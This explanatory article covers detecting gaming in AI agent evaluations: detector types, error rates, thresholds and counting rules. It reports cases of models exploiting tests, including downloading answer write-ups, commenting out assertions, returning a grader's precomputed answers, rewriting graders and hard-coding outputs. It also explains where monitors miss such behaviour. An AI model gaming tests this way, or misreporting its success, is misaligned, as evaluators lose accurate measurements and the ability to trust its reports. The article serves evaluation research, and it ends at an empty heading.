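# Detecting gaming in AI agent evaluations: false positives, false negatives and what a detection rate of zero shows

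## Gaming, the detectors that look for it and their two kinds of error

An agent evaluation tests how well an AI agent carries out practical tasks, such as repairing software or finding security holes. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, typically a command line, a code interpreter or a web browser, in a loop. The model issues a command, receives the result and issues the next command, until it submits an answer. Each attempt at a task is called a run. The evaluation software saves a transcript of each run, containing the instructions, the agent's messages and tool calls, the results of those calls and, where available, the agent's written reasoning. An automatic grader then scores the submission, for example by running a set of tests on the repaired program. Such graders check the submission and usually ignore how the agent produced it.

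Gaming means getting a better score by exploiting the test instead of doing the intended task. Much of the literature calls it cheating or reward hacking, a term from the training of AI systems by reward. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman place the problem in the gap between what a task should measure and how it is built, regardless of the agent's motives. In CAISI's *Background* to the same work, whether a run counts as gaming depends on what the evaluator intended, so it can count even if the prompt did not forbid the shortcut.

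CAISI sorts its cases into two categories. In solution contamination, the agent obtains information that reveals the solution. One example comes from Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from past hacking competitions in which the agent must break into a system or examine files to find a secret string. GPT-5 used the command line to download a write-up of the challenge from the internet, searched it for the characters that begin the string, and submitted the match, which was correct and passed. In grader gaming, the agent exploits a weakness in the scoring. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in open-source software, o4-mini received a bug report about an assertion (a check that stops the program when some condition fails) that failed when certain keys and values overlapped. The report suggested removing the duplicates. o4-mini instead disabled the assertion by turning it into a comment,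 and the tests passed.

Successful cases like these made up well under 1% of CAISI's logs on both benchmarks, so a small random sample would probably miss them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) generates thousands of transcripts in its evaluations, each dozens of pages long, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. Evaluators therefore automate the search.

### What each kind of detector reads

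A detector is any automated procedure that marks runs as suspected gaming, and each mark is a flag. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "scanner" for tools that search transcripts, from plain string matching to language models. Other detectors don't use the transcript. These differences in input matter because a detector can't catch gaming that leaves no trace in its input.

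The score is the easiest evidence to check. Successful gaming raises scores, so an implausibly good result deserves a look. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a 2025 post by an independent evaluation organisation, describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code found the correct answer that the grader had already computed, returned it, and disabled the step on which the timing depended, making the program appear to finish almost instantly. METR found cases on its research-engineering tasks by picking out anomalously high scores and inspecting those runs by hand. This method misses failed attempts at gaming, because they don't produce high scores. It also fails on tasks with a maximum score, such as the many other METR tasks that award either 0 or 1, because a gamed 1 looks the same as an earned 1. For those tasks, METR had another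 language model examine the outputs. When METR tried both methods on one set of runs, each missed cases that the other found.

To check a finished program with held-out tests, the evaluator shows the agent some of the tests and hides the rest. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, withheld a random 30% of the tests for each programming problem, up to ten, and treated any program that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one as potential gaming. A program that merely stores the answers to the visible tests will probably fail the others. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, subtract the pass rate on hidden tests from the pass rate on visible ones. In their database task, the visible tests try each type of query separately and the hidden tests combine them. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was actually a lookup table of memorised test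 inputs. But hidden tests measure whether a program generalises, which is not quite the same as whether the agent gamed the tests. An honest program that overlooks an unusual case also fails them, and Gabor and colleagues saw rough shortcuts pass both sets.

A narrower check compares the test files before and after the run and flags any edit or deletion. It needs no judgement and rarely misses such changes, but a change does not prove gaming. In six of Gabor and colleagues' runs, Google's Gemini deleted the testing script although its solution was correct, apparently out of a trained habit of tidying up. On SWE-bench Verified, the grader restores the original test files before scoring, so an edit to them may indicate attempted gaming but cannot raise the score.

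Keyword search looks for particular words in a transcript. To find examples for MALT, a dataset of labelled transcripts, METR (2025) searched for words such as "cheating", "exploit", "hack" and "fast path", alongside other methods. Keyword search is fast and easy to repeat, but it depends on the agent using the expected words. Dubois and colleagues show this limitation with a related behaviour, an agent's refusal to continue a task. They found a few refusals by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but manual reading then showed that models also refused in very different words, especially across model generations.

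An LLM judge is a language model that an evaluator prompts to read a run and decide whether it contains gaming. It can follow the meaning of a passage and may recognise a trick that nobody wrote a rule for. Judges can be given very different material, so "we used an LLM judge" is an incomplete description of a detector unless the evaluator also states what the judge was given. Gabor and colleagues gave theirs the problem statement and the final solution file, which excluded anything the agent tried and later removed. The monitor in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reviews the full sequence of reasoning and actions, and CAISI's reviewer models receive the transcript and information about the intended solution.

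The most laborious approach traces where an answer came from. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) apply it to hacking tasks of the Cybench type. They put a run's steps in order, then find the first step that actually attacks the target and the point at which the secret string first appears. The agent earned the string if it came from the target after a real attack, and looked it up if it came from an outside source. If the string appears only in the agent's reasoning, human reviewers decide whether the agent worked it out, remembered it from training, guessed it or picked it up from a leak. The order of steps matters because the commands alone can be ambiguous. Printing the readable text inside a program file, for example, may be ordinary analysis or may expose an answer that someone left in the file. A keyword detector that Milner and colleagues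 built around such commands flagged earned and unsupported answers at nearly the same rate.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of leak for agents that answer questions by searching the web: search results that point to the benchmark itself, pages that supply the context behind a question, and pages that state the answer. Tracing like this is limited by what was recorded. Transcripts alone omit, for example, which storage the agent's environment could access and how the system assembled the grader's input. *BenchShield* (2026) proposes recording these directly from the evaluation infrastructure.

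Evaluators often run a quick, indiscriminate detector first, then a careful one on the runs it flags. In *FrogNano*, Sordoni, Cui and colleagues (2026) applied rules to a small coding agent's commands and code changes. The rules flagged 546 of 2,499 runs, and an LLM judge upheld 31 of those. METR likewise used its two methods only to choose runs for people to review. A search produces a null result when the detector flags no runs or when none of the flags survive review.

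### Four outcomes for 1,000 runs

Any detector can flag an honest run, which is a false positive, or miss a gaming run, which is a false negative. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 runs, of which 100 contain gaming and 900 are honest, and the detector flags 80 of the gaming runs and 45 of the honest ones. These figures are made up, but they fall within the range that METR reports for its best judges on MALT.

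| | Gaming runs | Honest runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The columns for gaming and honest runs give the detector's error rates. Sensitivity, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of gaming runs that the detector flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-negative rate is the share of gaming runs that it misses (20 of 100, or 20%). Specificity is the share of honest runs that it leaves unflagged (855 of 900, or 95%). The false-positive rate is the share of honest runs that it flags (45 of 900, or 5%).

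Precision, calculated from the top row, is the share of flagged runs that contain gaming, here 80 of 125, or 64%. More than a third of the flags are therefore wrong, even though the detector wrongly flags only one honest run in twenty. Honest runs outnumber gaming runs nine to one, so even a low error rate on honest runs can produce many false flags relative to the number of gaming runs caught.

Prevalence, the true share of runs that contain gaming, is 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The detection rate, the share of runs that the detector flags, whether rightly or wrongly, is 125 of 1,000, or 12.5%. Published results often give only a detection rate, and it is tempting to read it as the prevalence. But an evaluator who has simply run a detector knows only the right-hand column of the table, 125 flagged and 875 not. The split between gaming and honest runs is exactly what the evaluator does not know.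 The two quantities are related as follows:

detection rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

With the figures above, that is 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.125. The first product comes from gaming runs that the detector caught, and the second from honest runs that it flagged by mistake.

With the same error rates, the gap between the detection rate and the prevalence depends on how many runs contain gaming. If all 1,000 runs are honest, the detector still flags about 50 of them, so the detection rate is 5% when the prevalence is zero. If half the runs contain gaming, it flags 400 gaming runs and 25 honest ones, so the detection rate is 42.5% when the prevalence is 50%. At a prevalence of 20%, the detection rate is also 20%, because the detector misses 40 gaming runs and wrongly flags 40 honest ones. Those 40 honest runs are still one in five of the 200 it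 flags.

In practice, detectors miss some gaming and also flag runs that contain none. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked their detector against 53 hand-labelled runs on a benchmark of scientific problems. The detector had flagged 31 of these runs, but people found that the agent had copied its answer from a source in 38. The rules in *FrogNano* flagged 22% of runs, and the judge upheld about 1%.

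### Moving the threshold

Many detectors give each run a score, and a run is flagged only if its score reaches a chosen threshold. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) used a judge that gives each run of a command-line task a suspicion score between 0 and 1. When the judge had the full transcripts, gaming runs averaged 0.96 and legitimate runs 0.18. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* reports detections with an average confidence of at least 5 on a scale from 1 to 10.

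If the scores of gaming and honest runs never overlapped, some threshold would separate them perfectly. They nearly always overlap, so lowering the threshold catches more gaming at the price of more false flags, and raising it spares honest runs at the price of more misses. For the same 1,000 runs, a detector might behave like this:

| Threshold | Gaming runs flagged (of 100) | Honest runs flagged (of 900) | Detection rate | Precision |
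|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 180 | 27.5% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 45 | 12.5% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 9 | 5.9% | 85% |
| Above every score | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined |

The runs and the 10% prevalence are the same in every row, so the evaluator's choice alone lowers the detection rate from more than 25% to zero.

The sensible threshold depends on how the flags are used. A low threshold makes sense if people will review every flagged run, because a false flag only takes some of their reading time. If the share of flagged runs is published without review, false flags distort the result. A judge that answers only yes or no also has a threshold, set implicitly by the wording of its prompt. Sordoni and colleagues told their judge that a false positive is worse than an abstention and that most of the runs it receives are false alarms, which pushes its verdicts towards "clean" as a higher cut-off would.

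Researchers often compare detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen gaming run receives a higher score than a randomly chosen honest run, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC can hide differences that matter in use, because it averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no evaluator would choose, while an evaluation uses only one. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) compares a small trained classifier with an LLM judge on runs from *Terminal Wrench*. Their AUROCs are almost equal, at 0.947 for the classifier and 0.951 for the judge, but when the threshold is set so that 5% of honest runs are false positives, the classifier catches 83% of the gaming runs and the judge catches 71%.

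Suppose a detector checks 1,000 runs and flags none of them. The top row of the table is then all zeros, and the 1,000 unflagged runs are split between the two columns in an unknown proportion. All 1,000 runs could be honest. It is also possible that 100 were gaming runs, which the detector missed because its threshold was too high or because the gaming left no trace in what it reads. The evaluator therefore can't tell from the zero alone how often the agent games the test.

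## What is being counted: attempts, successes and disputed cases

A zero also depends on what the evaluator chose to count. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 combinations of model and agent software on 20 very long programming tasks, five times each. An LLM judge gave each of the 1,300 runs a suspicion score between 0 and 1. In 13.8% of the runs the score reached 0.3, the level for a first step towards an exploit, such as probing the grader or opening a solution file. In 10.2% it reached 0.85, the level for submitted work that contains a deliberate bypass of the grader. The benchmark's defences stopped all 132 of these runs from earning the reward, so the rate of rewarded bypasses was zero.

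### Loophole, attempt, success and intent

A report of gaming can mean that a task has a loophole, that an agent tried to use one, that the attempt raised the score, or that the agent knew it was cheating. In practice, these do not always occur together.

A loophole exists in a task whether or not any agent uses it. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, looked for loopholes in their 26 long engineering tasks by telling agents to maximise the score without doing the engineering. In some trials, they also gave agents the grader's source code. Such trials show what needs repair, but not how often agents would look for loopholes without those instructions. Ordinary runs can also reveal weak tasks. When CAISI searched its runs on CVE-Bench, where an agent must attack a server through a known vulnerability, it found that several models had exploited loopholes in the same few tasks.

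Attempts can be common even where successes are rare or absent. On Cybench, all 14 models that CAISI compared tried to guess the secret string from the wording of at least one challenge, and some did so in most of their runs. No guess was right. Looking up the answer online did work, but CAISI found only four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited test files, also without effect. An evaluator who counted only successful guesses or successful test edits would report zero for every model, even though every model had made attempts.

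Whether an attempt succeeds depends on the grader as much as on the agent. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole and colleagues found attempts in 38 of 2,912 ordinary runs (1.3%), and only eight of those runs earned any reward. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader works from its own clean copy of the code. GPT-6.1 Sol tried and failed to recover the hidden test cases by running through possible seeds of the private generator. An evaluator correcting the benchmark's scores needs to adjust only the eight rewarded runs, and setting those to zero lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points. The full set of 38 is a better guide to what the same agents might do under a weaker grader.

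Two counts of "exploits" may not measure the same thing, even when they use the same cut-offs. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing faulty systems, borrows the cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.85 from *SWE-Marathon*. But its upper tier covers more than bypassing a grader, because it includes an agent that deliberately applies a temporary recovery where the task calls for a lasting fix.

Intent is the hardest of the four to establish. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, leaves it out of its definition of gaming. After o3 had produced a plan to exploit one task, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits were in line with what users wanted. A count restricted to knowing violations would exclude those runs, even if they badly distorted the score.

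### What a filter on success loses

Reviewing only the runs that passed removes most of the evidence of attempts, although it saves a lot of reading and a failed run cannot have inflated the score. In *EvilGenie*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code hard-coded answers on three of the 145 problems whose tests were sound. According to Gabor and colleagues' breakdown, two of those three programs failed even the visible tests, because the agent had stored answers to only a few of them. Counting only the hard-coded programs that passed would lower the rate from 2.1% to 0.7%.

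METR's count for o3 on RE-Bench, its set of research-engineering tasks, mixes the two approaches. On three tasks, a suspiciously high score came from gaming, so METR read every run of those tasks and found many more cases, most of which it could not have found from the scores alone. On the other tasks it read only the high-scoring runs. The published total of 39 gaming runs in 128 therefore includes failed attempts only on the first three tasks, which account for 73 of the runs. METR found no gaming in the high-scoring runs among the other 55, but it did not check the rest for failed attempts.

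A detector can acquire the same blind spot in training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solve competition programming problems in up to three rounds, with feedback from the visible tests after each. In one version of the setup the agent could edit both its solution and the test file, and in the other only its solution. Twelve hidden tests per problem showed whether the program really worked. Jiang and colleagues then gave each run two labels, mostly with the help of an LLM judge:

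- The behaviour label is positive if the final files contain tampered tests, hard-coded outputs, special treatment of known inputs or another bypass of the evaluation.
- The outcome label is positive only if, in addition, the run passes the visible tests and fails a hidden one.

Of the 15,200 runs with editable tests that they set aside for testing, 2,478 (16.3%) are positive for behaviour and 333 (2.2%) for outcome.

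Their detectors read the numbers that the model computes internally while it writes, or while it rereads the finished files, and turn them into a suspicion score. Jiang and colleagues trained each detector once on each label. They computed the AUROC separately for every programming problem and averaged the results, so that a detector could not do well merely by recognising which problems invite gaming. For the runs with editable tests they obtained:

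| What the detector reads | Trained on behaviour: finds attempts | Trained on behaviour: finds successes | Trained on outcome: finds attempts | Trained on outcome: finds successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over the whole answer | 0.962 | 0.752 | 0.303 | 0.987 |
| The eight most suspicious words or word fragments | 0.981 | 0.721 | 0.650 | 0.968 |
| A second reading of the finished files | 0.998 | 0.819 | 0.133 | 0.927 |
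| The files plus a question about truthfulness | 0.990 | 0.815 | 0.149 | 0.882 |

An AUROC of 0.133 is much worse than guessing. Given one run with an attempt and one honest run on the same problem, that detector rated the honest run as more suspicious about 87% of the time. This is largely because the outcome label used in training treats a failed attempt as a negative example, so the detector learned to classify failed tampering as honest.

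Nearly all the successful exploits in the training data came from runs with read-only tests, where the agent could not tamper with anything. This could have confounded the comparison, so Jiang and colleagues retrained two of the detectors on editable-test runs alone, with equal numbers of positive examples. The behaviour-trained versions still reached 0.94 and 0.99 on attempts, while the outcome-trained versions reached 0.44 and 0.18. On read-only tests the gap was much smaller, and some detectors reached about 0.99 with either label. A detector trained on successful exploits can therefore sometimes detect attempts, but evaluators can't rely on it to do so. If it finds nothing, the log may still contain many failed exploits.

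The prompts were designed to produce high rates of gaming. They told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and the read-only version added that recognising the example inputs and printing their answers was acceptable. When Jiang and colleagues removed these permissions, gaming on read-only tests fell from 22% to 0.9%. With editable tests, removing the phrase did not lower the rate, which was 16.3% before and 19.5% after. An agent with explicit permission to hard-code is arguably not gaming at all, and the behaviour label doesn't settle this because it records only what is in the files.

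### Disputed cases

Reviewers have to decide what counts as an attempt. In one RE-Bench task, the agent must write a program that gets a language model to solve coding-contest problems. In many runs, the agent wrongly assumed that the contest answers were in its data and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as gaming because the model seemed to have picked up the habit from gaming in training, but conceded that it is unclear whether trying to read non-existent answers is cheating. METR reports 12 gaming runs out of 28 on this task, including some in which o3 rewrote the grader to return a perfect score. If all 12 were disputed, excluding them would lower the RE-Bench total from 39 to 27 of 128 runs, or from 30% to 21%.

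METR left another task out of the total. The task's instructions allow only a small set of operations, and models often used forbidden ones and scored very well. METR could not tell whether they did so as a strategy or had forgotten the rule. Under CAISI's definition the reason would not matter, and these runs would probably count. METR counted eight gaming runs in 1,087 (0.7%) on HCAST, its larger collection of software tasks. In two of the eight, o3 ignored a C template and wrote its solution in Python. A reviewer who considered this disobedience rather than gaming would report six (0.6%).

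Gabor and colleagues had to decide how to classify programs that solve part of a problem and guess the rest. One of Claude Code's programs solved small inputs by brute force and printed 0 for all large ones, because 0 was usually right. The researchers called such programs heuristic solutions and put them in a separate category of undesirable behaviour, because they might be an honest best effort. They treated Gemini's deletion of test files after a correct solution the same way. The table shows how other classifications would change the rates on the 145 problems with sound tests.

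| What counts as gaming | Codex (OpenAI) | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Gemini CLI (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers and altered tests (the reviewers' decision) | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| The same, plus heuristic solutions | 1.4% | 22.8% | 0.7% |
| The same, plus heuristic solutions and deleted test files | 1.4% | 22.8% | 4.1% |

Claude Code's rate rises elevenfold under the second definition, and Gemini overtakes Codex under the third. Gemini's 0.7% comes from a single run, and whether that run was gaming is debatable. The agent edited the testing script because it believed the script handled input and output wrongly, and the edit removed the time limit. Its final program was also correct under the original script. The reviewers counted the edit as gaming. If they hadn't, Gemini's rate on these problems would have been zero.

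*EvilGenie* also contains nine problems with faulty tests. One asks for any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions. For the input 1, any positive integer paired with 1 is valid, but the test accepts only 20250126 and 1. An agent can hardly pass such a test without hard-coding the expected answer. Codex hard-coded the answer on four of the nine problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Gabor and colleagues counted these cases as gaming but reported them separately. Pooling all 154 problems would give Codex a rate of 3.2%, or 0.6% if hard-coding answers to faulty tests did not count as gaming.

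On these nine problems, the reviewers accepted some workarounds and counted others as gaming. One program calculated the right number but hard-coded how many decimals to print, because the tests required a different precision for each answer. The reviewers accepted this. In another problem, the tests wrongly required a zero where the instructions allowed only positive integers, and the program had a special rule to produce it. The reviewers counted this as gaming because the program gave a wrong answer to pass the tests. I think both decisions are defensible, but with only nine problems, each one changes an agent's rate by 11 percentage points.

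### Runs, tasks, steps and patterns

Evaluators who agree on every case can still publish different rates if they count in different units. For example, an invented log covers 20 tasks, with ten runs per task and 40 steps per run. A step is one command and its result. On one task, the agent overwrites the grader's timer in all ten runs, taking two steps each time, and succeeds in six. In one run of a second task, it spends four steps searching for an answer file and finds nothing. In one run of a third, it edits a test file in a single step, with no effect. Of the 200 runs, 60 pass.

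| Unit | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt | 12 of 200 | 6% |
| Runs with a successful attempt | 6 of 200 | 3% |
| Passing runs that passed through gaming | 6 of 60 | 10% |
| Tasks with at least one attempt | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Steps that belong to an attempt | 25 of 8,000 | 0.3% |
| Distinct patterns | 3 | none |

The rate per run measures how often the agent behaves this way on this mix of tasks, and a single weak task can dominate it. Repairing or dropping the task with the timer would leave two attempts in 190 runs, about 1%. In METR's tests, o3 likewise gamed one RE-Bench task in all 21 runs, and without that task the overall rate would be 17% instead of 30%. The rate per task is less sensitive to a single weak task, but it tends to rise with the number of runs, since each further run is another chance to see a first case on a task. Counting steps makes it easier to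 find the passage in a transcript, but long runs dilute the rate. Counting distinct patterns helps with repairs, but the count depends on how finely the evaluator divides them, and there is no natural total for calculating a rate.

Some studies use a unit larger than a single attempt. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), an agent can play several text games in a row with its memory intact, and the whole series counts as gamed if the agent used an exploit in any of them. The series is the unit because gaming often begins only after the agent has gathered experience. Counting by series can raise the rate considerably. If each game independently had a 5% chance of being gamed, about 40% of ten-game series would count as gamed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that reports state the unit, the number of independent runs and the rule for deciding cases.

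When the count is zero, the rate is zero in any unit, but the choice of unit still affects how impressive the result sounds. If the invented log contained no attempts, one evaluator could report none in 20 tasks and another none in 8,000 steps, and both would be describing the same 200 runs.

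## False positives: what a flag is worth

Some of the runs a detector flags may be honest. In the invented log of 1,000 runs from the first section, one run in ten contained gaming and 64% of the flags were right. When gaming is much rarer, as it often is, most flags can be wrong even if the detector flags few of the honest runs.

### Why rarity matters

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 runs (1%) contain gaming. The detector has a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 5%, close to the 83.3% and 4.6% that Gabor and colleagues quote for METR's judge. On average it flags 8.5 of the 10 gaming runs and 49.5 of the 990 honest ones. Only 8.5 of the 58 flags are correct, a precision of about 15%. If 30% of the runs contain gaming, the same detector flags on average 255 of the 300 gaming runs and 35 of the 700 honest ones, and its precision is about 88%.

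| Prevalence | Gaming runs flagged | Honest runs flagged | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.85 of 1 | 49.95 of 999 | 5.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 8.5 of 10 | 49.5 of 990 | 5.8% | 15% |
| 10% | 85 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 13.0% | 65% |
| 30% | 255 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 29.0% | 88% |

In the first two rows the prevalence differs tenfold and the detection rate hardly moves, because nearly all the flags come from honest runs. The general formula is:

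precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The same relation is simpler in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a run contains gaming by the ratio of sensitivity to false-positive rate, which is 17 here. At a prevalence of 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 17:99, and at 30%, they rise from 3:7 to 51:7. Half the flags are correct when one run in 18 contains gaming.

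When gaming is rare, catching more of it raises precision only slightly. At 1% prevalence, even perfect sensitivity would raise the precision of METR's judge only from 15% to 17%. Lowering the false-positive rate helps much more. Gabor and colleagues' GPT-5 judge missed the same share of gaming as METR's judge but wrongly flagged only about 1% of honest runs. At 1% prevalence, its precision would be about 46%.

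In some logs, far fewer than 1% of runs involve gaming. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes an open model whose developers audited 4,352 runs and confirmed gaming in four, all repeated attempts at one task. If those four were the only cases, the detector in the table would flag three or four of them and about 217 honest runs.

Precision measured on one set of runs therefore doesn't carry over to another set with a different prevalence. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, tested OpenAI's judges on ChatGPT conversations in which problem behaviour was deliberately made more common than in ordinary use. This is sensible because a test set needs enough bad cases to measure anything, but the same judges would be less precise on ordinary traffic.

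### Where false alarms come from

Honest code can fail a hidden test. In *EvilGenie*, 14 programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Gabor and colleagues reviewed them and found gaming in seven, heuristic shortcuts in three and honest attempts in four. Three of the honest programs used an inefficient algorithm, and the fourth overlooked an unusual case. Each of the four failed only one hidden test, so a rule that required two failures would not have flagged any of them. Gabor and colleagues still chose to flag programs after one failure, because agents often combine a general algorithm with hard-coded answers, and such programs can pass many of the hidden tests.

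Honest failure can also look like gaming when the agent reports its own progress. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a task in which an agent must match orders with delivery records. The agent sees a score, which is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can raise this score by dropping orders from the list or marking unfinished ones complete. In the first of three scripted runs, the agent handles three of six orders and drops the rest. In the second, it handles three and marks all six complete. In the third, it works through all six but makes mistakes on three. All three runs score 100% with half the work correct. A detector that flags every gap between the score and real progress would therefore flag the third run too, although the agent was honest.

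Sometimes an agent's working habits look like tampering. In *EvilGenie*, Gemini deleted the test script only after it had run and every test had passed. The detector compares the test files before and after the run, so it can't distinguish these deletions from ones that prevent a failure. Gabor and colleagues count six deletions in one passage and five in another. Gemini was the only one of the three commercial agents to change the test files, and the reviewers accepted just one of its changes, an edit, as gaming. Most of this detector's flags were therefore false alarms under their definition. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) instead counts any modification of the test files as gaming, even if the final answer is correct. Under that definition, Gemini's deletions would arguably be true positives.

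LLM judges also wrongly flag legitimate code. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution, which took a correct approach but contained an adjustable parameter. It also flagged programs that calculated the right answer and then hard-coded how many decimals to print. One of them compares its result with a list of known values and prints the matching one, so the code looks very much like a lookup table of stolen answers.

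*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia et al., 2026) describes a detector that guards against two more kinds of false alarm. The detector traces each correct answer to the output of a command, a source the agent read, or text the agent typed by hand. A hand-typed answer with no calculation behind it is suspicious, but some tasks permit a direct answer, so an LLM judge checks whether the task required a calculation and clears the answer if it did not. The detector also searches the agent's messages for admissions of copying or hard-coding. It has to recognise negation to avoid flagging an agent that says it will not hard-code anything.

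Vague task rules and missing background information also produce false flags. CAISI's reviewer models often mistook legitimate solutions of hacking challenges for unintended ones, because the secret string in such challenges can be hidden in many different ways. The reviewers became much more reliable once they had the official solutions. On CVE-Bench, the instructions forbade agents to look up "any additional information" about the vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the target's source code. CAISI clarified rules like this one in several benchmarks, and false positives fell.

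### Fewer false alarms, more misses

A stricter prompt or voting rule has the same cost as a higher threshold: it clears more honest runs, but also the gaming runs that resemble them. Kezendirane measured this on 60 runs by a small Llama agent, including 14 with an attempt to manipulate the score and 35 honest failures. The monitors were language models that read a log of the agent's actions and a summary of their effects:

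| Monitor and prompt | Gaming runs flagged (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, checklist of two forbidden actions | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 8B, separate questions about completion and manipulation | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, separate questions | 9 | 1 |

Changing the small model's prompt removed all 20 false alarms but lost nine of the 13 detections. The more capable model, given the same material, recovered five of those nine and raised one false alarm. A better detector can therefore reduce the trade-off between missed gaming and false alarms, although 14 gaming runs are too few for a precise comparison. Extra evidence alone did not reduce this trade-off for the small model. When Kezendirane added the summary of effects to the action log, the checklist version caught 13 gaming runs instead of 10, but its false alarms among the honest failures doubled from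 10 to 20.

Another way to be stricter is to ask for several verdicts. Sediqin and colleagues take three votes from GPT-5.5 on each unclear case and count it as gaming only if a strict majority votes that way. Otherwise the case counts as clean. They say they accept missing some gaming to avoid accusing honest runs.

The effect of a voting rule depends on how the votes err. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 runs contain gaming, that each vote has the 85% sensitivity and 5% false-positive rate used above, and that the votes' errors are independent of one another.

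| Votes needed for a flag | Gaming runs flagged (of 10) | Honest runs flagged (of 990) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 8.5 | 49.5 | 15% |
| One of three | 10.0 | 141.2 | 7% |
| Two of three | 9.4 | 7.2 | 57% |
| Three of three | 6.1 | 0.1 | 98% |

Requiring two votes out of three improves on a single vote in both columns, because independent mistakes rarely coincide. Requiring all three removes nearly all the remaining false flags but misses about four gaming runs in ten. Voting helps less in practice, since a model that misreads an adjustable parameter once will probably misread it again. The detector in *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, built for the code-optimisation benchmark GSO, takes a majority of repeated verdicts from GPT-5 alone. CAISI combines different models, which probably share fewer mistakes.

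### A sensitive filter, then human review

The usual remedy is to let the detector flag too much and have people check the flags. CAISI deliberately began with "overzealous" reviewer models, which flagged, for example, every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. Its staff then read the flagged passages, removed the false positives and refined the instructions. They saved their verdicts to test later versions of the system on the same cases.

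Reading only the flagged transcripts can save a lot of time. If a person needs half an hour per transcript, reading all 1,000 runs takes 500 hours. When 1% of the runs contain gaming, the detector with 85% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate reduces this to 58 transcripts and 29 hours. The reviewer still spends about three and a half hours per confirmed case, compared with 34 minutes when the prevalence is 30%. A more sensitive filter requires more reading. In the table of votes, flagging runs with at least one vote of three would catch almost every gaming run but leave about 151 transcripts to review.

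Reviewers save further time if the detector points to the right place in a transcript. CAISI's models return message numbers for this purpose, but reviewers can't fully rely on such pointers yet. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) inserted gaming commands into real transcripts of research agents and asked language models to locate them. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69% of the gaming commands, but only 55% of the commands it marked were gaming. Even when a transcript contains a real case, a reviewer may therefore have to read well beyond the marked lines.

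Human reviewers cannot catch gaming in runs that a filter has already excluded. Jiang and colleagues first sent their LLM judge only the runs that had passed the visible tests or changed the test files. This filter was adequate for counting successful gaming but too narrow for counting all attempts. Among the runs with read-only tests, the judge found 16,490 cases of hard-coded or specially treated inputs. When it later reviewed the skipped runs, it found another 4,302, about a fifth of the final total.

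A second model can do part of the checking. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions for signs that agents had overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. These behaviours overlap with gaming but can also occur outside tests. When the first judge called a case severe, a second model had to write the best argument for the agent's innocence and then decide whether the verdict should stand. The researchers used the disagreements to revise the judge's instructions. In the public part of the data, the judge flagged 34.7% of sessions for overstated success and 14.7% for weakened checks, but called only 1.8% and 1.9% severe. It was sometimes unclear from the transcripts whether the user had tacitly accepted a skipped check. Benchmark runs with written rules mostly avoid this problem.

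### How many flags people upheld

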